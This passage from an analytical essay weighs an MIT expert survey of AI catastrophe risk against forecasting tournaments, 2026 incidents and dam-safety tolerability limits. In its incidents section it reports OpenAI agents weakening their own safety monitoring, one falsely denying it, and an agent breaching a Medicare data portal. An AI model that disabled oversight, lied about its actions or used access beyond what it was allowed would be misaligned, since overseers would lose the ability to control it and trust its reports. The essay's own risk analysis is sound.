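Any estimate from 2.5% to 100% is within a factor of ten of the Metaculus forecast of 25%. Every average in the MIT survey was at least 5%, even with mitigations, so all 24 categories fall in this range, including toxic content. Because any answer above 2.5% would also fall in it, agreement within a factor of ten doesn't provide much support for the panel's estimates.

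The Metaculus question is also a poor match. Its threshold for deaths is a thousand times lower than the MIT survey's, although its financial threshold is twice as high. It concerns malfunctions, so it seems to exclude criminals and armies using AI that works as they intend, which is the whole of the weapons and cyberattacks category. The 36 forecasters also gave their 25% for a period of about seven years. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about 19% over five years, and the MIT survey's threshold of a million deaths would presumably lower it further.

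Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their figures differ from the tournament's and attribute the difference to their more lenient definition. That explanation is largely right. LEAP's ninth round would have given them better support, but it closed a week after MIT announced the survey's results.

Agreement within a factor of ten is also too loose for most purposes. Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 2% and 20% would agree by that standard, but they are on opposite sides of most arguments about AI policy.

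### Specialists or forecasters

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast for 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. They suspect that participants sought evidence for what they already thought.

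A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

One reason to trust the superforecasters is that they have often been right about other subjects, whereas nobody has scored the MIT panelists' past predictions. The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers, because the outcomes for 2100 won't be known for decades. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among the 30 AI experts, the fifth who predicted best had a median of 0.03% for 2030, less than a tenth of the figure for the whole group.

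But the best fifth was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored well mainly because they could predict one another's views, and they are a small community that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts. It is doubtful that this skill makes them better at estimating the risk of a disaster.

The superforecasters have done badly on AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* checks the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that can now be answered. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

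More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

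The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on climate technology because they expected slower change. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts predicted $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of the long-term risks.

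Todd's results are about how fast AI improves, not how much harm it does. The two are connected, though, since LEAP's experts thought a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 was about 12 times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Someone who underestimates the pace of progress will therefore tend to underestimate the danger too.

The tournament's follow-up survey suggests that superforecasters and experts disagreed about the danger of AI mostly because they disagreed about what advanced AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. Before being told to assume anything about progress, the superforecasters who responded put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the experts put it at 2%, about nine times higher. When both groups were told to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' figure rose to 1%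 and the experts' to 6%, still six times higher. Todd's scores don't show which group is right about what such AI would do.

The choice between experts and superforecasters matters less in newer forecasts. Superforecasters gave LEAP's smaller disaster a slightly higher probability than experts did. They now also expect faster progress than experts on at least one measure. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

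Karger and colleagues also found that the tournament participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This favours the MIT panel, because if specialists exaggerate mainly about the end of the century, a survey that stops in 2030 should be less affected. Still, Ezra Karger, who led the tournament, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of this kind, a warning that applies to both groups.

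### Events since the panel answered

Ten months after the panel's last round, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" over the previous year in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research. Several incidents in 2026 involved these abilities, and the incidents can be compared using the survey's severity scale.

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving by mid-October. In June, one of the company's agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said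 its direct effects were minor.

That description suggests one of the two lowest levels of the scale. For privacy, a leak of identifiable data about up to 1,000 people is minor harm, and a leak about more than a million is severe. The agent might have done severe harm with the same skill if the portal had held more records and been less well protected, so the level is a poor measure of how dangerous the behaviour was.

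The scale is even less suited to two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company's agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been harmlessly over-persistent but had no satisfying explanation. Weakening a monitor injures nobody directly, so both cases belong at the bottom of the scale, even though they are more relevant to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals than many accidents that cost millions.

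People using AI to attack others have done more damage. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the earlier rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

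These counts don't correspond to a level on the scale, because 830 breaches could do very little damage or a great deal. The British agency also said the attacks used no new methods and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This fits one panelist's prediction that well-funded organizations would keep up their defences while ordinary people could not.

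The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October is the largest of these events with a known cost. Hackers took about $6.3 billion, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The loss falls within the severe level, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion, and it would take 16 thefts of that size to reach the catastrophic threshold.

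AI's part in the theft is disputed. Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only novelty was this tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, and that the other steps needed no AI.

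If Segal is right, the theft belongs under AI security vulnerabilities rather than weapons and cyberattacks, the category people would probably think of first. It may not count as harm from AI at all, because North Korean hackers stole from cryptocurrency exchanges long before such tools existed, and a group willing to spend months on fake interviews might well have found another way in. Attributing all $6.3 billion to AI assumes that the theft would have failed without the tool.

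### What fifteen months can show about a five-year risk

About fifteen months of the survey's five years have passed without an event that plainly reached the catastrophic level. This is very weak evidence that the panel was too pessimistic. If a 21.5% risk is spread evenly over five years, there is a 94% chance of getting through the first fifteen months without such an event. With a 1% risk, the chance is 99.7%. Someone who initially gave the two estimates equal weight should now give the higher one about 48.5%. The shift should be smaller if the danger grows as AI improves, because most of the risk would then lie in the later years.

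If the 21.5% estimate is right and the risk is spread evenly over the forecast period, the chance of a catastrophe in the time remaining is now about 17%, lower only because less time is left.

The severe incidents are harder to interpret. Suppose an expert had put 10 points on catastrophic harm from AI security vulnerabilities, 20 on severe harm and 70 on the lower levels. If the Binance theft counts, harm in this category has already reached the severe level, and the expert has to reassign the 70 points. The catastrophic probability would rise to 33% if the expert kept the original ratio between severe and catastrophic harm, but would stay at 10% if all 70 points went to severe harm.

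How relevant the exchange theft is to catastrophic risk depends on whether severe and catastrophic losses have the same causes. If both happen because companies connect AI tools to valuable systems before they can secure them, the theft is a warning about something larger. It is almost irrelevant if a catastrophe would require something quite different, such as an engineered virus.

Even for financial losses, one theft can't show how much rarer larger losses are, and the chance of a catastrophe depends heavily on that. As a rough calculation, assume that AI contributes to one theft as large as Binance's every fifteen months. If losses ten times larger are ten times rarer, the chance of a single $100 billion loss within five years is about 22%, which happens to be close to the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks. If they are a hundred times rarer, the chance is less than 2%. It is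 also questionable whether the Binance theft should count as an AI event.

Very few organizations hold $100 billion that a hacker could steal, so a loss of that size would more probably come from an attack on many victims at once through software they all use. The autumn's attacks were closer to that pattern than the Binance theft was, although each was far smaller. More than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of them, but if that share stays the same when the total doubles, the number they exploit doubles too.

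## Whether a 10% chance of catastrophe would be tolerated in other fields

Saeri and colleagues argue that other fields would not accept probabilities as high as the panel's. They write in their discussion that under "many" risk governance frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable and mitigation would probably be compulsory. In their conclusion, they write "most" instead of "many". Thompson makes the same comparison with nuclear power and aviation in MIT Sloan's press release, but gives no figures for either.

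The paper cites only two documents for this claim, both about the safety of American dams. Guidelines for one kind of structure in one country can't show how much risk most frameworks would allow. But dam engineers publish their limits as numbers, so readers can check how far the panel's estimates exceed them.

### How a tolerability limit works

A tolerability limit is the highest probability of a given harm that an organization will normally accept. British regulators developed the idea for hazardous industries, and dam engineers later adopted it. It is based on the fact that nobody can make a dam perfectly safe.

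The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) cover 360 dams and dikes in the western United States. The limit for each facility depends on how many people a failure would kill.

| Deaths if the event happens | Highest annual probability | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.001 |
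| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

For failures that would kill ten people or fewer, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. The agency points out that the average American's chance of dying in a given year from any cause is about 90 times higher, so living below such a dam adds little to that risk. Between 10 and 1,000 deaths, the limit falls as the death toll rises, so that expected deaths stay at one per thousand years. Beyond 1,000 deaths the limit stops falling, because the agency would rather spend its money on dams that are more likely to fail. The last row of the table applies this constant limit to a disaster far larger than the agency had in mind.

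The second document the paper cites explains the reasoning behind the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' risk limits for dams and levees. The limits themselves appear in the Corps' *Interim Approach for Risk-Informed Designs for Dam and Levee Projects* (2022), a bulletin that expired in October 2024. For the person or group most at risk, the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A separate limit covers events that kill many people, because the Corps thinks society minds one large disaster more than many small accidents, even if the accidents kill more people in total. Risks above this second limit are "unacceptable except in exceptional circumstances".

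Aviation limits are stricter still. For large airliners, US and European regulators require any failure that would destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight. For an aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year, that is about 1 in 250,000 a year for each such failure.

### The panel's estimates against the dam limits

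A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, if the risk is the same every year. If every catastrophe killed exactly a million people, the expected toll would be about 21,000 deaths a year, which is 21 million times the 0.001 deaths a year in the first three rows of the table. But those rows stop at 1,000 deaths. For a disaster that kills a million, the limit is a probability of one in a million a year, and 2.1% is about 21,000 times that limit. The panel put dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, which is 4.7% a year, or 47,000 times the limit.

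However, the risk is within the Army's limit for individuals. 21,000 deaths a year among eight billion people is a risk of about 1 in 380,000 for the average person, nearly 40 times lower than the limit. Some people would face a higher risk than the average, but nobody knows who they are. The argument that AI risk is intolerable therefore depends on treating mass death as worse than the same number of separate deaths. Most people probably think it is worse, but that is a value judgment, and the survey didn't cover it.

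Pragmatic mitigations would barely change the comparison. Even with them, the panel gave every category at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, or about 1% a year, which is 10,000 times the limit. Saeri and colleagues conclude that meeting normal standards would take much more action.

Even the estimate for toxic content is 10,000 times the limit, which is a reason to doubt the numbers. A panelist who put just one of their 100 points on catastrophe gave a probability 2,000 times the limit, and staying within it would have meant entering no more than 0.0005 points. Hardly anyone filling in a questionnaire thinks in such small numbers, so the survey could not have shown that a risk was tolerable by the standards applied to dams.

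### Catastrophes that kill nobody

The calculation assumes a million deaths, but a loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy also counts as catastrophic in the survey. Neither dam agency has a numerical limit for such events.

The Bureau of Reclamation began paying more attention to accidents that kill no one after the 2017 spillway failure at California's Oroville Dam. More than 180,000 people had to leave their homes, and rebuilding cost over $1 billion. The agency now plots the probability of such accidents against their cost to identify the worst, but it sets no limit on this risk. It accepts that paying for the damage if it happens may sometimes be the best choice. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers also considers economic losses, but only after the risk to life, and it sets no fixed limit on them.

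A 2.1% annual chance of losing $100 billion amounts to an expected loss of $2.1 billion a year. That is less than half a percent of what Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the world already loses to cybercrime. A government might well want to reduce this risk, but few would call it intolerable.

The answer therefore depends on which catastrophes the panelists had in mind, which the survey didn't record. But even if events that kill a million people made up only a hundredth of the 10%, their annual probability would be about 0.02%, still 200 times the dam limit.

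### Engineering and opinion

Estimates of dam failure also depend on expert judgment, though less than the AI panel's estimates do. The Bureau of Reclamation takes the probabilities of floods and earthquakes from established procedures, but relies mostly on experts' judgment to estimate how the dam will respond.

They do so one step at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reservoir has a 1 in 100 chance each year of reaching a dangerous level. If it does, there is a 5% chance that water starts to erode the foundation, then a 20% chance that nothing in the ground stops the erosion, and a 10% chance that emergency repairs fail. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000 a year. For each step, the experts start from even odds or a known frequency and adjust for the dam's design, history and condition. A facilitator challenges answers that look unreasonable, and usually gives outliers less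 weight.

The MIT panel instead gave one probability for the whole path from today's AI to a catastrophe, and the researchers weighted every answer equally. Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes it easier to arrive at very small numbers, and giving outliers less weight would probably have lowered the panel's averages. The agency can also base its estimates of deaths on about 60 floods and dam failures from the past hundred years, while there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes.

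A 10% estimate would have to be about 20,000 times too high for the true risk to fall within the limit for a million deaths. The participation of worried volunteers, the use of means and the tendency toward an even split could together have inflated the figures several times over, perhaps even tenfold, but not 20,000-fold.

Even the most sceptical forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave estimates above the limit. The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030. Spread over the eight years from 2022, that is about 12 in a million a year, or 12 times the limit.

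Someone who thinks AI has no realistic way to kill a million people by 2030 can still reject the conclusion, but they need to argue for that view, not just criticize the survey's methods. Numbers this small are also hard to trust. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers gives extra scrutiny to any claim that a dam whose failure could kill 1,000 people has less than a one in a million chance of failing each year, because methods for estimating such low probabilities are limited.

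### One dam, one owner

The Bureau of Reclamation applies its limits to each facility separately, while a risk category in the survey covers every AI system in the world. If all 360 of the agency's dams and dikes were separate facilities exactly at the 1 in 10,000 limit, there would be a 16% chance of at least one failure in five years. That is higher than the survey's 10%, even though each one would meet the standard.

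In the same way, 21,000 AI systems could each be within the limit, with a one in a million chance per year of killing a million people, and together produce the 2.1%. The catastrophic risk from the most advanced models is much more concentrated. If 20 developers shared it equally, each would have an annual probability of about 0.1%, a thousand times the limit. For fraud or disinformation, where millions of people misuse many different tools, it is much less clear what the "facility" would be.

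A dam also has an owner who can lower the reservoir or pay for repairs. A developer can withhold a model, but no single owner can reduce the risk of a race between developers or of mass unemployment.

Even for dams, exceeding the limit doesn't make action compulsory. Engineers at the Bureau of Reclamation must write a reasoned case for or against acting, and a good enough case can justify leaving the dam as it is. When they have little confidence in an estimate, they first try to improve it. The agency also writes that its guidelines make no "broader claims about what failure threshold is tolerable", but Saeri and colleagues use the guidelines to make something close to such a claim.

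The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' exception for "exceptional circumstances" allows a dam's benefits to be considered. A supporter of rapid AI development could argue that AI's benefits should count too. About 60 million people die worldwide each year, so AI would offset 21,000 expected deaths if it improved medicine enough to cut annual deaths by 0.035%. But the Corps makes this exception only where reducing the risk further is unjustified or not feasible. The MIT panel expected cost-effective measures to reduce all 24 risks. If the panel is right, AI would not qualify for the exception until someone had taken those measures.

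Saeri and colleagues are right that a 10% chance of a million deaths is far above the risk dam engineers accept. They haven't shown that it would be unacceptable under most risk frameworks, that the same chance of a purely financial catastrophe would be intolerable, or that mitigation would automatically become compulsory.

### From the estimates to policy

Saeri and colleagues call for stronger mitigation, rules that governments can enforce, international coordination, and reforms to markets and labour protection. The survey supports some of these proposals more than others.

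Stronger mitigation is the conclusion the data come closest to supporting, since the panel expected less harm in all 24 categories if governments and companies made an effort. Whether that effort is worth its cost depends on the size of the catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, the panel's estimated probability of catastrophe was 9.5 percentage points lower with mitigation. If the catastrophe is a loss of $100 billion, that reduction is worth $9.5 billion, and a worldwide programme costing $50 billion would cost more than it saved in this category alone. If the catastrophe is a million deaths, the same programme would save 95,000 expected lives at about $530,000 each, which is less than rich countries often spend to prevent a death.

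The paper also calls for urgent action and says that the window for avoiding catastrophe "is narrowing". That may be true, but the survey did not test it, because the panel answered within three months and was not asked whether the chance to act was shrinking.

The case for enforceable rules also assumes that voluntary measures won't be enough. The panel's estimates don't test this assumption, because the expected reduction in harm could come from either voluntary or compulsory measures. The paper lists regulation, liability, compulsory insurance, transparency and monitoring as ways to make developers bear costs that now fall on the public.

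Saeri and colleagues say the risks that remain under pragmatic mitigations are "consistent with" developers facing pressure to neglect safety. Those risks are equally consistent with the problems being technically hard, in which case fines would achieve less than research. The better argument for rules is about moral hazard and competition, and it depends little on the survey.

The case for international coordination depends even less on the panel's views. Pathogens and computer worms cross borders, and a country that slows its own developers may lose ground to another, so there is good reason to want treaties. The survey can't show whether the panel thought treaties would work, because its list of actors had no separate entry for international organizations.

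The main evidence for economic reform is that power centralization and inequality both stayed at 11% under pragmatic mitigations. Choosing a remedy is hard because reducing one listed risk may increase another. Breaking up a dominant AI company would spread power, but it would also add competitors to a race that the panel considered one of the most severe risks. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would ease the race but might entrench them. The authors acknowledge that interventions can bring new trade-offs, which the survey did not examine.

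They also mention that if a risk is catastrophic and nobody can reduce it, the right response may be to restrict the technology, pause its development or prepare society for the consequences. A government can't choose among these options based on a high probability alone.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics think such warnings are themselves harmful. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) responds to calls for slower AI development that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX made in September 2026. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms, and points out that the warnings came as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. In Lennard's view, people who profit from AI would rather discuss a hypothetical apocalypse than the pollution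 and military uses they are answerable for now.

Lennard was criticizing technology executives rather than the MIT survey, which is a poor example of the problem. Its list of risks includes discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, job losses and environmental harm as well as weapons and AI pursuing its own goals, and few of the panelists are known to work for frontier AI companies.

The objection still applies in part to how the researchers present their results. The headline figure counts risks that might become catastrophic, so it includes a present harm only if that harm could become enormous. An AI recruitment tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants does real damage, but far less than a million deaths or $100 billion. A reader who used the 18 categories as a list of priorities could easily overlook it.

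Some evidence suggests that policy already leans towards dramatic threats. TechTarget argues that governments respond quickly to cybersecurity and national security risks, and much more slowly to unfairness, job losses and concentrated power. Its example is a US executive order on voluntary early government access to advanced models, which followed reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panelist who co-founded the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model may still be the wrong tool for hiring decisions.

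But TechTarget uses the survey to argue for a broader policy. It treats the panel's concern about power and incentives as a reason to look beyond security, so here the survey draws attention to other problems rather than away from them. Some measures would help with both kinds of harm. A rule that makes companies report serious incidents could reveal a biased hiring system as well as an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network. Money and staff are limited, so attention to catastrophe could take resources from other work, but neither Lennard nor the survey measures whether it does.

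### Who has used the survey

As of early December 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly said it used the survey to write a rule, set a budget or change a product. Six months is a short time for that, and a company may use a ranking internally without announcing it. Burnham presents the results to business leaders as a way to sort through many AI risks, but doesn't name a business that has used them this way.

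The MIT team plans to examine public documents from influential AI developers and other large companies to see whether they are addressing the risks, and whether their efforts are in proportion to the experts' concern. The team will have to decide how to measure that concern. A company that concentrates on competitive dynamics would look sensible if the measure were mean severity, but less so if it were the panel's top concerns. Public documents also show only what companies say they do, so a bank that has quietly tightened its fraud controls could look worse than one that has published a long statement of principles.
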